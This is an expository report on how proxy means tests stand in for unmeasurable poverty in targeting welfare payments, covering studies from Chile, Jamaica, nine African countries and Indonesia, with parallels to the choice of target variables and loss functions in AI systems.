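# Choosing measurable proxies for what a deployed model should optimize: evidence from poverty targeting and from AI systems

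## How a proxy means test turns an unmeasurable goal into a score

People who build a model to make or guide decisions can rarely measure what they want from it. A welfare ministry wants its money to reach families who live badly. A company with a chat assistant wants people to be better off for having used it. Goals like these are called latent goals because designers cannot observe them directly. Designers replace a latent goal with a proxy, which is a quantity they can record. If a model learns to predict or increase the proxy, data scientists call the proxy the model's target variable, or label.

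Poverty relief has one of the longest records of using measurable proxies. Since 1980 governments have used proxy means tests, formulas that estimate a household's consumption or income from visible traits such as its roof, its members' schooling and the things it owns. Officials use the estimate to decide who gets help, or how much. The formulas are far simpler than a modern AI system, and economists have spent decades checking them against careful surveys, which makes it unusually easy to see what each proxy leaves out.

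### Why governments do not just check incomes

The obvious way to find the poor is to ask applicants what they earn and check the answer, which is called a means test. Rich countries check the answer against records. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022) describes how, when a Greek family applies for the Social Solidarity Income, software fills in much of the form from the tax authority's files. Officials can also look up every working-age adult's employment and pension.

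In poor countries many people farm, trade on the street or take casual work, and no employer reports their pay to a tax office. *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, a 1995 World Bank study by Grosh and Baker, describes the difficulties of measuring their income. Applicants have a reason to understate their earnings, and the payroll and tax records that might reveal this cover few people, mostly the better off. Even an honest answer can mislead, because cash income omits the crops a family grows and eats, and a labourer's pay in the harvest month is a poor guide to annual income.

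Programmes used simple means tests anyway, with odd results. In Belize, hospital clerks were supposed to set fees on a sliding scale, but they put nearly every patient in the same very low income category. Nobody had raised the thresholds since 1967. In the Dominican Republic, social workers sometimes interviewed patients while a crowd listened and joined in. Grosh and Baker suspected that the long wait and the unpleasantness deterred the less needy about as well as the questions did. Jamaica's food stamp programme sent a social worker to check whether a home looked grossly inconsistent with the reported income, but gave her no form or scoring weights. The programme delivered 56 percent of its benefits to the poorest 40 percent of people, whereas a lottery would have delivered about 40 percent.

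All these officials were already looking at houses and families. They just made no systematic use of what they saw.

### From Chile's form to a general method

*Focalización De Programas En Chile* (Larrañaga, 2005) traces Chile's proxy means test to municipal social assistance committees that the government set up in 1979. A year later the committees received a standard form, the Ficha CAS, named after their Spanish initials. A social worker visited the home and noted fourteen facts about location, housing, schooling and work. Each answer carried points, such as 4 for cooking with gas or electricity, 2 for coal or paraffin, and 0 for wood. The social worker added up the points and could tell the family on the spot whether it qualified. *The Targeting of Government Programs in Chile* reports that the score came to govern access to cash transfers, water subsidies, social housing and childcare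 centres.

Grosh and Baker report that the points came from earlier work in which statisticians reduced a national nutrition survey to a single socio-economic index, then looked for the items that were easiest to collect and best predicted that index. They got a correlation of 90 percent. But the form was then a proxy for an index that was itself a proxy for living standards, and the high correlation is not evidence that the index tracked living standards well.

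The score still worked tolerably well. In the two programmes that relied on it most, 72 and 62 percent of benefits reached the poorest 30 percent of the population, at a cost of about US$5 per assessment. But the form overstated rural poverty and had no way to record two families crowded into one dwelling. Because the points were public, applicants also knew which answers to bribe a social worker to falsify. This is an example of manipulation, which means changing the inputs to a score, or the score itself, without changing what the score is meant to measure.

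In 1987 Chile introduced a successor with 50 variables, which a computer scored using a formula the government kept secret. A decade later, living conditions had changed so much that the items no longer distinguished the poor from everyone else, and officials had to rework the weights. This loss of accuracy, as conditions change from those in the data used to build a model, is called drift.

In 2014, Larrañaga, Herrera and Falck called the approach exhausted in *Hacia un nuevo mecanismo de identificacion de usuarios de programas sociales*. They argued that after thirty years people had learned how to get a low score, and that the state now held enough records on pay, property and vehicles to rule out the well-off directly. Chile, which had pioneered the method because it lacked such records, switched in 2016 to a means test that draws on them.

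The idea spread to other places that still lacked the data. Grosh and Baker defined it generally as a formal algorithm that uses household or individual traits correlated with welfare to stand in for income, welfare or need. The steps are as follows.

1. Statisticians survey a sample of a few thousand households and record in detail what each consumes, including home-grown food, gifts and an estimated value for living in a house the family owns. They divide by the number of members. This costly, trusted figure is the reference measure, the one against which they can check a proxy.
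2. For the same households they note traits that an official could later collect cheaply.
3. They run a regression, which gives each trait a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to recorded consumption. Most later tests predict the logarithm of consumption, which makes a 10 percent error count the same for a rich family as for a poor one. Grosh and Baker describe no such step.
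4. Officials collect the traits alone from everyone else and add up the weights. The total, a prediction of consumption, is the household's score.
5. The government sets a cutoff, and households that score below it get the benefit.

The loss function defines "as close as possible" in step 3. It is a formula for prediction error that training minimizes. Grosh and Baker used ordinary least squares, where the loss is the sum of the squared gaps between recorded and predicted consumption. The traits do not have to cause consumption to predict it. Owning a telephone does not make a family prosperous, but that does not matter if the aim is to identify the poor rather than to explain why they are poor.

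### Counting the mistakes

In an invented village of ten households, four consume less than the poverty line of $20 per head a week. The ministry has money for four households, so it pays the four with the lowest predicted consumption per head.

| Household | True consumption ($) | Poor? | Predicted consumption ($) | Paid? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | yes | 16 | yes | correct |
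| B | 15 | yes | 25 | no | wrongly left out |
| C | 18 | yes | 18 | yes | correct |
| D | 19 | yes | 21 | yes | correct |
| E | 24 | no | 19 | yes | wrongly paid |
| F | 27 | no | 24 | no | correct |
| G | 31 | no | 30 | no | correct |
| H | 38 | no | 33 | no | correct |
| I | 45 | no | 37 | no | correct |
| J | 60 | no | 42 | no | correct |

Household B is poor but gets nothing because it lives in a solid house from better days. It is one of four poor households, so the exclusion error, the share of households that should be selected but are left out, is 25 percent. Household E earns a decent wage but is paid because it rents a shack. It is one of four paid households, so the inclusion error, the share of selected households that should not have been selected, is also 25 percent.

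Let P be the number of poor households, S the number selected and C the number that are both poor and selected. Exclusion error is (P − C)/P and inclusion error is (S − C)/S, so the two errors match when S equals P. In that case, each poor household the rule misses is replaced by one that is not poor.

The two error rates diverge when the number of places changes. With money for two households, the ministry pays A and C, so inclusion error is zero and exclusion error is 50 percent. No formula could lower that exclusion error, because two payments cannot reach four poor households. With money for six, the ministry pays all four poor households and two that are not poor, so exclusion error is zero and inclusion error is 33 percent. Grosh and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting either rate without considering the size of the programme. Inclusion error also depends on the denominator.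 Some authors divide the number of non-poor households paid by the number of all non-poor households, so paying household E gives a rate of one in six, or 17 percent.

A ministry can also apply the poverty line directly to the predictions instead of fixing the number of places. In the village, only A, C and E score below $20, so only they receive payments. This misses two of the four poor households, an exclusion error of 50 percent, and one of the three payments goes to a household that isn't poor, an inclusion error of 33 percent.

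### What the Jamaican simulation found

Grosh and Baker used a survey of about 4,000 Jamaican households from November 1989 and counted as poor everyone in the bottom 30 percent by consumption per head, which put the line at J$2,875. They built up the formula one class of traits at a time, each time dividing an imaginary budget of J$1 million equally among those the formula placed below the line. They called exclusion error "undercoverage" and inclusion error "leakage".

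| Traits in the formula | R-squared | Undercoverage (%) | Leakage (%) | Poverty severity after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | .11 | 100 | 0 | nobody paid |
| + housing | .21 | 92.0 | 31.4 | .041 |
| + family | .36 | 41.3 | 33.7 | .033 |
| + durable goods | .41 | 41.0 | 34.2 | .033 |
| Five strongest traits only | .34 | 47.7 | 36.1 | .036 |
| No formula: equal payment to all | – | 0 | 70.0 | .043 |

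R-squared is the share of the variation in consumption between households that the formula accounts for. The severity index takes each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, squares it, and averages the result over the whole population. Squaring gives the deepest poverty the most weight. The index was .047 before any payment.

Even the fullest formula missed two in five poor people, a rate that Grosh and Baker called disappointing. These errors were fairly mild, since half of the people it missed were in the tenth of the population just below the poverty line, while 17 percent were in the poorest tenth. Its two error rates differ because it selected about 27 percent of the population, while 30 percent were poor.

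Grosh and Baker say a good trait should correlate closely with welfare and be something an official can verify. The table shows that these requirements can conflict badly. A home's location can't be faked and a visitor can inspect its walls, but a formula using only location and housing traits missed at least 92 percent of the poor. Nearly all the improvement came from adding family traits such as household size, schooling and employment, which are harder to confirm. Durable goods are harder still to verify, because a family expecting a visit can move a radio or a bicycle to a neighbour's house, though a refrigerator is difficult to move. In Jamaica, durable goods improved the formula so little that Grosh and Baker thought it might work just as well without them.

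To test how much lying would hurt, Grosh and Baker had a random quarter of the households add a person to the family, hide any secondary schooling, and conceal a radio, fan, stereo or motorbike. The results barely changed, with undercoverage at 40.2 percent and leakage at 34.3 percent. This is reassuring about little besides scattered lying, because real applicants do not lie at random. Those just above the cutoff have the most to gain from lying, and an official who knows the weights can tell them exactly what to hide.

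The main evidence for the policy argument is in the last column, where imperfect targeting lowered severity more than no targeting. Spreading the budget over everyone gave each recipient J$73 and lowered severity from .047 to .043. Dividing it among only those selected by the fullest formula gave each recipient J$286 and lowered severity to .033.

That conclusion is sound for total poverty at a fixed budget, but the scheme based on location and housing came out ahead of equal payments, .041 against .043, even though it gave nothing to 92 percent of the poor. It did so because the few poor people it reached received J$2,110 each. Anyone who thinks each poor family has a claim to help will find this a strange sort of success. Grosh and Baker also mention no separate test sample, so they apparently scored each formula on the same households they used to set its weights, which makes a formula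 look more accurate than it is.

### What each layer replaces

Between a family's welfare and its payment lie four substitutions, and each can go wrong while the others hold.

Consumption per head stands in for welfare. Grosh and Baker preferred it to income because people are less inclined to hide what they spend and because spending varies less over the year. But two families with the same consumption per head can live very differently because their needs differ. The measure treats a household of four as needing four times what one person needs, whereas Larrañaga and his co-authors use a scale in which needs grow with the square root of household size, so four people need only twice as much as one. They also cite studies from Ireland and the United Kingdom that estimate the extra cost of a member's disability or illness at 20 to 38 percent of household income.

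Visible traits then have to stand in for consumption, and in Jamaica they left 59 percent of its variation unexplained. These traits also change slowly, so someone who loses a job still has a diploma and a water connection. In Grosh and Baker's simulation for Lima in 1990, during an economic crisis, the full formula missed 54 percent of the poor. They suspected that many educated people had recently become poor, and noted that homes still counted as connected to water and power systems that had largely stopped working.

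Less visibly, the regression also replaces the goal of reducing poverty with that of reducing squared error. Grosh and Baker acknowledged that least squares is, strictly speaking, the wrong tool. It gives errors for rich households the same weight as errors for poor ones, although nobody intends to pay the rich. For example, the location-only formula classified nobody in Jamaica as poor. With so little data, the prediction that minimizes squared error is roughly the area's average, and every area's average lay above the poverty line. Location did contain useful information, but the squared-error loss discarded it. An algorithm by Ravallion and Chao, which minimizes poverty directly, used only the distinction between town and country and missed only about 21 percent of the poor, though 57 percent of the benefits leaked to people who weren't poor.

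Grosh and Baker used least squares regardless, because it was simple and familiar and could handle many traits at once. Their own comparison mostly supports this choice. With five traits, least squares missed 48 percent of the poor, against 42 percent for the poverty-minimizing algorithm, but its leakage was 36 percent against 40, and poverty severity was almost the same under both. The wrong loss function seems to matter most when the inputs carry little information. Fitting the formula only on the poorer half of the population is an easy partial remedy. The share of the poor missed then fell to 13 percent, but part of that gain comes from an easier sorting problem, because the richer half was also excluded from the test.

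Finally, the cutoff turns a need that varies by degree into a yes-or-no decision, so a family a dollar below it gets the full payment and a family a dollar above it gets nothing. Grosh and Baker called their choice of cutoff essentially arbitrary. When they raised it to the fortieth percentile and kept the poverty line where it was, undercoverage fell by about ten points and leakage rose by about five. With the budget spread thinner, the severity index improved slightly less than it had under the lower cutoff. Whether that outcome is worse depends on how one weighs missing a poor family against paying each family less, which a regression can't determine.

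### The same layers in an AI system

An AI system that sorts people has the same parts as a proxy means test. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they had chosen what their models should predict. One of them, working on a model to inform university admissions, proposed to predict whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that figure. The parts of this project correspond to those of a proxy means test as follows.

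| Layer | Proxy means test | Admissions model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent goal | a household's welfare | a student's success at university |
| Target variable | recorded consumption per head | a grade average above 3.0 |
| Inputs | housing, schooling, assets | facts available when the student applies |
| Loss function | squared error | some measure of wrong predictions |
| Decision | pay those below a cutoff | advise on whom to admit |

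A target variable's construct validity is the degree to which it captures the goal it is meant to measure. The interviewees weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a target would demand and how easily it would carry over to other institutions. They compromised on validity but not on predictive performance. One interviewee would not proceed with a project unless the model reached 0.7 on a standard accuracy scale where 0.5 is guesswork. This is probably because accuracy, unlike validity, comes as a single number. Guerdan and colleagues also cite Mussgnug's argument that researchers who estimate poverty from satellite images describe the task as "predicting poverty" when they are measuring it, and so judge the work by how well it matches the recorded figure without asking whether that figure is a good measure.

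The loss function also caused trouble for another interviewee's team, which built a tool to grade school essays from one to six. The team judged it by the most prominent measure in the field, which penalizes a grade by the square of its distance from the right one. The more accurate model never awarded a six, and some students who would not accept that submitted the same essay dozens of times. A squared penalty rewards cautious grades near the middle of the scale, much as it rewarded caution when the location-only formula classified no Jamaicans as poor.

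The last layer is the cutoff. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cutoff usually comes from a budget or from a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse. It also distinguishes choosing the people who are worst off from choosing those whom help would benefit most, which the poverty formulas do not do. A model that predicts need accurately can therefore still be the wrong guide to where help does the most good.

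AI systems differ from proxy means tests in two ways. First, a proxy means test begins with a survey that statisticians designed to measure consumption, whereas the data scientists in the interviews mostly made do with what their institutions had already recorded. Hospitals, for example, have billing data and use cost in place of medical need. An AI developer may therefore have no reference measure to check the target against. Second, a proxy means test only predicts consumption, whereas a model that ranks posts or answers questions acts on people to raise its target variable, and training can then widen any gap between the target and the goal.

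## Nine African countries: whom the standard test misses

Because a proxy means test is built from a consumption survey, economists can use that survey to count the families the formula gets wrong. *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2016) did this for Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. Earlier simulations had used different traits, cutoffs and measures of success, which were often not stated clearly. Brown and colleagues used the same method for all nine countries, with World Bank surveys from 2009 to 2014 that ranged from 2,650 households in Uganda to 10,265 in Burkina Faso.

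The standard formula predicts the logarithm of consumption per head from facts that programmes usually collect. These include the type of toilet, the materials of the floor, walls and roof, the cooking fuel, the size and makeup of the household, and the schooling and occupation of its head. The formula includes the region but not the village, because the survey visits only some villages and a programme has to score families in all of them.

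The study uses two poverty lines for each country, one with 20 percent of people below it and one with 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is close to the World Bank's poverty rate for Africa, which was 43 percent in 2013. The lower line identifies the very poor.

### What the formula got wrong

The formula's R-squared averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.64 in Burkina Faso. The average in seven earlier studies was 0.52, so this formula was typical. The other averages below give larger countries more weight.

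| | Line with 20% below it | Line with 40% below it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people predicted to be poor | 8% | 37% |
| Inclusion error | 48% | 31% |
| Exclusion error | 81% | 36% |
| Both errors, if the share selected equals the share who are poor | 51% | 32% |

The first three rows show the results of applying the poverty line directly to the predictions. At the lower line, the formula classified only 8 percent of people as poor, although the line was set so that 20 percent were. It missed four in five of the poor, and almost half of the people it selected were not poor. In Mali it placed a single household below the line, and that household was not poor, so both error rates were 100 percent.

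The last row uses the same predictions but selects the 20 percent of people with the lowest scores, whatever those scores are. Exclusion error then falls from 81 to 51 percent, and in Mali from 100 to 55 percent, so a good part of the 81 percent comes from the cutoff. An error of 51 percent is still poor, though a lottery for the same number of places would have an exclusion error of 80 percent.

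Most of the people wrongly included were not far above the line. The errors were more serious among the poorest fifth, for whom the formula predicted consumption averaging 50 to 100 percent above what the survey had recorded, depending on the country. Families with the same consumption also got very different scores. Brown and colleagues recall fieldwork on a Nicaraguan cash programme in which villagers attributed the choice of recipients to a lottery or to God, and say their own scatter plots make this understandable.

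### Why the poorest look better off than they are

The overestimate at the bottom follows from how least squares works. Let y be the logarithm of a household's recorded consumption, ŷ the formula's prediction and e the error, so that y = ŷ + e. Least squares leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions. If they were correlated, someone could reduce the squared error further just by stretching or shrinking all the predictions. Because ŷ and e are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

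Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(e)

R-squared is the predictions' share of this total, Var(ŷ)/Var(y). It is below 1 for any imperfect formula, so predictions always vary less than the truth. The covariance of ŷ with y is also just Var(ŷ), since e contributes nothing. The slope of a line that relates predicted to actual consumption is therefore

Cov(ŷ, y)/Var(y) = Var(ŷ)/Var(y) = R²

The formula has an R-squared of 0.53, so families whose log consumption is one unit below the mean get predictions that average only 0.53 units below it. The formula therefore overestimates the consumption of poor families and underestimates that of rich ones.

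The predictions can still be right on average. Families with a given score will have average log consumption close to that score, but families with a given low consumption will have scores that are too high on average. The first comparison matters for forecasting consumption, and the second for finding the poor.

Suppose log consumption is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 20 percent of people are below the poverty line. The line is then at −0.84. If the formula's predictions are also normally distributed and have an R-squared of 0.53, their standard deviation is √0.53, or 0.73. The line is 0.84/0.73 = 1.16 of the predictions' standard deviations below the mean, so the formula classifies only about 12 percent of people as poor, instead of 20 percent.

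The average prediction for a family exactly on the line is 0.53 × −0.84 = −0.45, which would place it at the 33rd percentile. Even a family at the 5th percentile has only about a 50% chance of a prediction below the line.

The actual exclusion errors were higher than the normal model implies. The error was 81 percent at a fixed line, where the model implies about 58, and 51 percent when the share is fixed, where the model implies about 41. This is partly because some countries had much weaker formulas than the average. Another likely reason is that the traits can get no worse than an earth floor and no schooling, and many households that share those traits differ widely in what they eat.

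This algebra applies to any model fitted by least squares to a noisy target, not just to models of poverty. Such a model will understate the extremes, which matters whenever a fixed threshold on the prediction triggers a decision. It matters much less when a system only ranks cases and takes the top few, because shrinking every prediction by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged.

### Changing the loss function and adding facts

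Least squares may be the wrong tool, so Brown and colleagues tried several loss functions closer to the purpose of identifying poor households. They also tried a longer list of traits, adding the water source, electricity, crowding, a separate kitchen and household assets. The table gives the results for the lower poverty line.

| Formula | Inclusion error, fixed line | Exclusion error, fixed line | Both errors, 20% selected |
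|---|---|---|---|
| Standard least squares | 48% | 81% | 51% |
| Quantile regression | 62% | 19% | 51% |
| Least squares on the poor only | 78% | 0.4% | 66% |
| Least squares on the poorest 40% | 67% | 16% | 55% |
| Standard least squares with more traits | 36% | 64% | 46% |

Quantile regression replaces the squared error with a lopsided penalty. At the 20th percentile, it penalizes overestimating a family's log consumption four times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. For families with given traits, it then predicts the level that the poorest fifth fall below instead of the average. These predictions are lower, so many more families fall under the line, and exclusion error drops from 81 to 19 percent.

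In the last column, where the number of places is fixed, quantile regression made exactly as many mistakes as least squares. It barely improved the ranking of families. Its apparent success came mostly from admitting many more of them, covering roughly two in five people, judging by the average errors. A ministry could have got much of the same effect by keeping the old formula and raising the cutoff.

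Fitting the formula only to poor households went further in the same direction and selected nearly everyone. Its inclusion error was 78 percent, almost the 80 percent that comes from paying the whole population. Its ranking was also the worst of the five, because data on poor households alone can't show what separates them from the rest. These results make the similar remedy that Grosh and Baker tried in Jamaica look less promising.

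A target that matches the decision more exactly can still be worse to train on. Brown and colleagues tried predicting the decision itself, poor or not poor, with two common methods, and the errors were substantially higher in every case. They do not say why, but a yes-or-no target discards information by treating a family a dollar below the line the same as a family with almost nothing.

Only the longer list of traits improved the ranking, and only slightly. It had nearly twice as many variables, raised the average R-squared from 0.53 to 0.61, and cut the error at a fixed share from 51 to 46 percent. Adding questions about hunger and recent misfortunes such as drought, where the surveys had them, made almost no further difference. Much of what separates very poor families from fairly poor ones does not seem to appear in anything an official would normally record.

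### Flat payments and simple rules

The number of targeting errors does not show how much a programme reduces poverty. Brown and colleagues therefore gave each country an imaginary budget equal to its poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line. With perfect information, this budget would end poverty. *Reaching Poor People* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017) quotes a journalist who compared the gap for the whole world with what Americans spend on lottery tickets each year, which makes poverty sound cheap to end.

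They used the lower line, so the poverty rate started at 20 percent. Everyone in a selected household got the same amount. The last column gives the Watts index, which averages the logarithm of each poor person's proportional shortfall over the whole population. It therefore gives the most weight to the poorest.

| Who gets the money | Poverty rate afterwards | Watts index afterwards |
|---|---|---|
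| Nobody | 20.0% | .067 |
| Everyone equally | 17.1% | .052 |
| People aged 65 or over | 18.1% | .058 |
| Children, up to three per household | 17.0% | .052 |
| Those the standard formula selects | 16.3% | .048 |
| Those quantile regression selects | 15.5% | .041 |
| Those the formula with more traits selects | 15.4% | .041 |

No method took even a quarter of the poor out of poverty. The standard formula beat an equal payment to everyone by less than one percentage point, and in Ethiopia, Malawi and Mali it did worse. Brown and colleagues say that simple rules do as well or almost as well as the formulas. On average, the simple rules did almost as well as the standard formula, but the two better formulas clearly beat them, especially on the Watts index.

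The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the standard formula, because the simulation paid only households whose predictions fell below the fixed line. In Mali, only one household in the survey did, the entire budget went to people who were not poor, and the poverty rate stayed at 20 percent. A sensible ministry would raise the cutoff until it had filled the programme's places, and the formula would then probably do better. The results are a sound warning against applying a poverty line mechanically to predictions, but weaker evidence about what a competent official could do with the same scores.

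Paying families in proportion to their predicted shortfall lowered the Watts index only from .067 to .066 in the simulation, because the predicted shortfalls were so inaccurate. Optimizing the right goal directly can also do worse than a cruder method if the search covers too narrow a set of rules. Brown and colleagues had a computer choose the payments that would minimize the index, but it searched only smooth formulas with no cutoff and reached .049. Quantile regression on the same traits, with flat payments, reached .041.

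Real programmes also work from old surveys. Five of the countries had interviewed the same households twice, one or two years apart, so Brown and colleagues could build the formula on one round and use it in the next. The standard formula reduced poverty to 16.1 percent without a delay but only to 18.6 percent with one, or 18.9 percent if officials also used the old traits. Paying everyone equally reduced it to 17.0 percent and paying for children to 16.8 percent, so both simple schemes did better than the delayed formula.

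Much of this damage again seems to come from the fixed line. With the share selected held at 20 percent, the delay raised the error by only about four to nine points in each country. At the fixed line, exclusion error rose from 55 to 96 percent in Nigeria but fell from 88 to 24 percent in Malawi, where the old formula now selected far too many people. These opposite swings more likely reflect a shift in the general level of recorded consumption between the rounds than changes in who is poor. Such a shift would have left the old predictions too high for the new line in Nigeria and too low in Malawi.

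### When the trusted measure is wrong

All these figures are calculated as if recorded consumption were accurate. But people forget what they bought, and an interview may fall in an unusual month. If a family's recorded consumption is too low for either reason, the formula will not predict the shortfall, and the audit will record a targeting mistake. Some of the apparent targeting error therefore comes from how consumption was measured.

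In the normal example, suppose a fifth of the variation in recorded consumption is noise unrelated to the traits. The formula's R-squared is 0.53 with recorded consumption, but it would be 0.53/0.8 = 0.66 with true consumption. With the share selected fixed at 20 percent, the audit would report an error of about 41 percent, while the real error would be about 34 percent.

Brown and colleagues tested for measurement error in the five countries with repeated interviews by averaging each household's consumption over the rounds, which should cancel some of the noise. At the fixed lower line, inclusion error fell in four of the five countries and exclusion error in three. But with the share fixed at 20 percent, the error fell in Malawi and Tanzania and rose in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda. Brown and colleagues conclude that measurement error plays some part but does not overturn the main results.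 That seems right, but the test is limited because a two-year average also hides real changes, so a family that became poor in the second year may not look poor in the average.

Errors in the reference measure can also make a formula look more accurate than it is. If a survey omits meals eaten away from home, and families with certain jobs eat out more, a formula fitted to that survey will underestimate those families' consumption just as the survey does, and the audit will show close agreement. Repeating the same survey would not expose the problem, because it would omit the same meals. This kind of audit also cannot show whether consumption per head was the right thing to measure. Brown and colleagues say they accept that measure for the purpose of the exercise.

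### The dispute over targeting

*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle 2018), the journal version of the audit, again reports that standard tests filter out people who are not poor but also exclude many poor people. By then the study had become part of a long argument over whether poor countries should target aid at all.

*Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) argues against poverty targeting and calls its record a "mass failure". A Swedish church organization paid for the research, and Kidd and Athias work for Development Pathways, a social policy consultancy. Brown and colleagues simulated a formula, but Kidd and Athias used surveys that record who actually receives benefits, so their figures include the effects of corruption, lost paperwork and families not applying. They examined 42 schemes and registries in 25 countries. Of the 29 that covered less than a quarter of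 their intended category, such as households with children, 12 had exclusion errors above 70 percent and 5 had errors above 90 percent. The universal schemes missed far fewer people. Mongolia's payment for every child missed 2 percent of children, and Georgia's old-age pension missed 1 percent of pensioners.

Their measure depends heavily on coverage. If a scheme reaches 10 percent of households, they take the poorest 10 percent as its intended recipients and count the share it missed as exclusion error. A lottery that reached 10 percent of households would miss 90 percent of its intended recipients, and one that reached 70 percent would miss 30 percent. They report a correlation of −0.80 between coverage and exclusion error as evidence that broader schemes work better, but lotteries of different sizes would produce a correlation of exactly −1. Comparing each scheme with a lottery of the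 same size is fairer.

| Scheme | Coverage | Exclusion error of a lottery | Actual exclusion error | Part of the lottery's error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 93% | 96% | none |
| Ghana, LEAP | 1% | 99% | 95% | 4% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 20% | 80% | 70% | 13% |
| Peru, Juntos | 16% | 84% | 46% | 45% |
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | 14% | 86% | 44% | 49% |
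| Uruguay, Asignaciones Familiares | 45% | 55% | 29% | 47% |
| South Africa, Child Support Grant | 71% | 29% | 13% | 55% |

South Africa's grant misses 13 percent of its intended recipients and Brazil's misses 44 percent, but both avoid about half of the mistakes that a lottery would make. Most of the difference in their error rates comes from the size of the schemes. Guatemala's scheme did slightly worse than a lottery, and Kenya's only a little better, as Kidd and Athias point out. Survey errors also affect the results most for the smallest schemes, since a small mistake in recorded consumption can easily move a family out of the poorest 1 percent.

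Kidd and Athias have a good reason for counting the poor families a scheme excludes, since those families get nothing even if the scheme selects better than a lottery would. Supporters of targeting often report the share of recipients who are in the poorest 40 percent of the population, which favours small schemes. An Indonesian cash programme scored 70 percent on that measure, while another study found that it missed 93 percent of the people it was meant for. Both figures can be true because the programme was trying to reach only the poorest 5 percent, so recipients could fall outside that group and still be in the poorest 40 percent.

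Kidd and Athias acknowledge that universal schemes cost more, but they leave cost out of their comparison. Hanna and Olken (2018) focus on cost in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*. They took surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru, fitted each country's formula on half of the households and tested it on the other half. They then varied the cutoff while keeping the budget fixed, so reaching more poor people meant making each payment smaller.

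Choosing between these outcomes requires a view of how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person. In the main calculation, a dollar's value falls with the cube of consumption, so a dollar given to someone who consumes half as much does eight times as much good. In Indonesia, the best programme by this measure paid only 19 percent of people and excluded 58 percent of the intended recipients, who were the poorest third of the population. In Peru, it paid 18 percent of people and excluded 52 percent of the intended recipients. Narrow targeting also did best when the assumed preference for the poor was much weaker or stronger.

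Kidd and Athias would count this exclusion error as a failure, but here it appears to be the best available choice. Much of the error is deliberate, since payments to 19 percent of people can reach at most 57 percent of the poorest third. Hanna and Olken report inclusion errors of only 7 and 6 percent, but they divide by everyone who is not poor. As a share of recipients, the measure used elsewhere in this report, both errors are about a quarter.

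Their method sometimes treats families with similar consumption differently, a drawback that the welfare total does not measure. At mid-range cutoffs, this happened about 30 percent of the time in Indonesia and 20 percent in Peru. Hanna and Olken also warn that their simulation uses a single survey, while real targeting lists go out of date between surveys, which adds to the errors.

Grosh and colleagues, in their World Bank book, argue that the budget determines which error matters more. If the budget can't cover all the poor, every payment to someone who is not poor displaces a poor family, so reducing inclusion error also reduces exclusion error. If it can, exclusion error becomes the main concern and inclusion error is mostly a matter of expense. They also call both errors "rather blunt measures", since neither shows how poor the excluded families are or how much recipients get.

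Grosh and colleagues read the audit as showing that proxy means tests cut the poverty rate about twice as much as demographic rules did. That is an average over all the formulas and all the rules, including weak ones such as paying only the elderly. The standard formula cut poverty by 3.7 points and the payment for children cut it by 3.0. Comparisons like this are behind the claim that simple rules do almost as well. The best formula cut poverty by 4.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the best demographic rule. Grosh and colleagues also note that none of the nine countries relies on a formula alone for its main programmes. All of them first choose poor areas and involve local communities, which the audit did not simulate.

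The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the budget is fixed. Kidd and Athias say universal schemes are much more popular, and Hanna and Olken accept that voters may pay for a larger programme if more of them benefit from it. Neither study measures how much larger the budget would become. In Indonesia, the best targeted programme pays 19 percent of people, and giving everyone the same payment would cost about five times as much. Dropping the targeting surveys would save little, since they cost 0.8 percent of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Peru. A rich country can recover a universal payment from the better-off through income tax, but about 88 percent of workers in Indonesia and 79 percent in Peru earn too little to pay any.

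## Indonesia: whose definition of poverty should count

The audit of nine African countries treated consumption per head as the true measure of poverty and counted every departure from it as a mistake. But villagers asked to name the poorest families among them may have good reasons to depart from it. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment from late 2008 and early 2009 in which economists working with Indonesia's statistics office compared the two approaches.

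The government had a practical motive. Its Direct Cash Assistance programme paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households, which it chose using local leaders' lists and a proxy means test. The World Bank estimated that in 2005–06 the programme missed 47 percent of the poor and sent 45 percent of its money to people who were not poor. Villagers protested, and over 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

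### Three ways to choose

The experiment covered 640 villages (strictly, neighbourhoods averaging 54 households) in three provinces. Each chosen household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The government fixed the number of recipients in each village, at about 30 percent of households overall. The researchers then randomly assigned each village to one of three methods for choosing them.

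- **Proxy means test (209 villages).** Officials went door to door recording 49 traits, and the households with the lowest predicted consumption got the money. The formulas, one for each district, had an average R-squared of 0.48.
- **Community ranking (214 villages).** A facilitator hung a string across a room, with one end for the poorest household and the other for the best off. He drew name cards in random order, and the meeting decided where each belonged. This took an hour and 40 minutes on average.
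- **Hybrid (217 villages).** Residents held the same meeting, and officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom of the ranking, checking one and a half times as many as there were places.

An independent company had first surveyed the consumption of 5,753 households, without mentioning the experiment. That survey was the reference measure, and about 35 percent of the households in it fell below a poverty line of roughly $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

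The formula misclassified 30 percent of all households, while the meetings and the hybrid each misclassified about 33 percent. A lottery for the same number of places would have misclassified about 44 percent. The formula missed 52 percent of poor households and the meetings missed about 54 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The meetings selected more families who were not poor. Alatas and colleagues report these families as a share of all non-poor households, which gives 18 percent for the formula and 23 percent for the meetings. As a share of recipients, the figures are roughly 41 and 48 percent.

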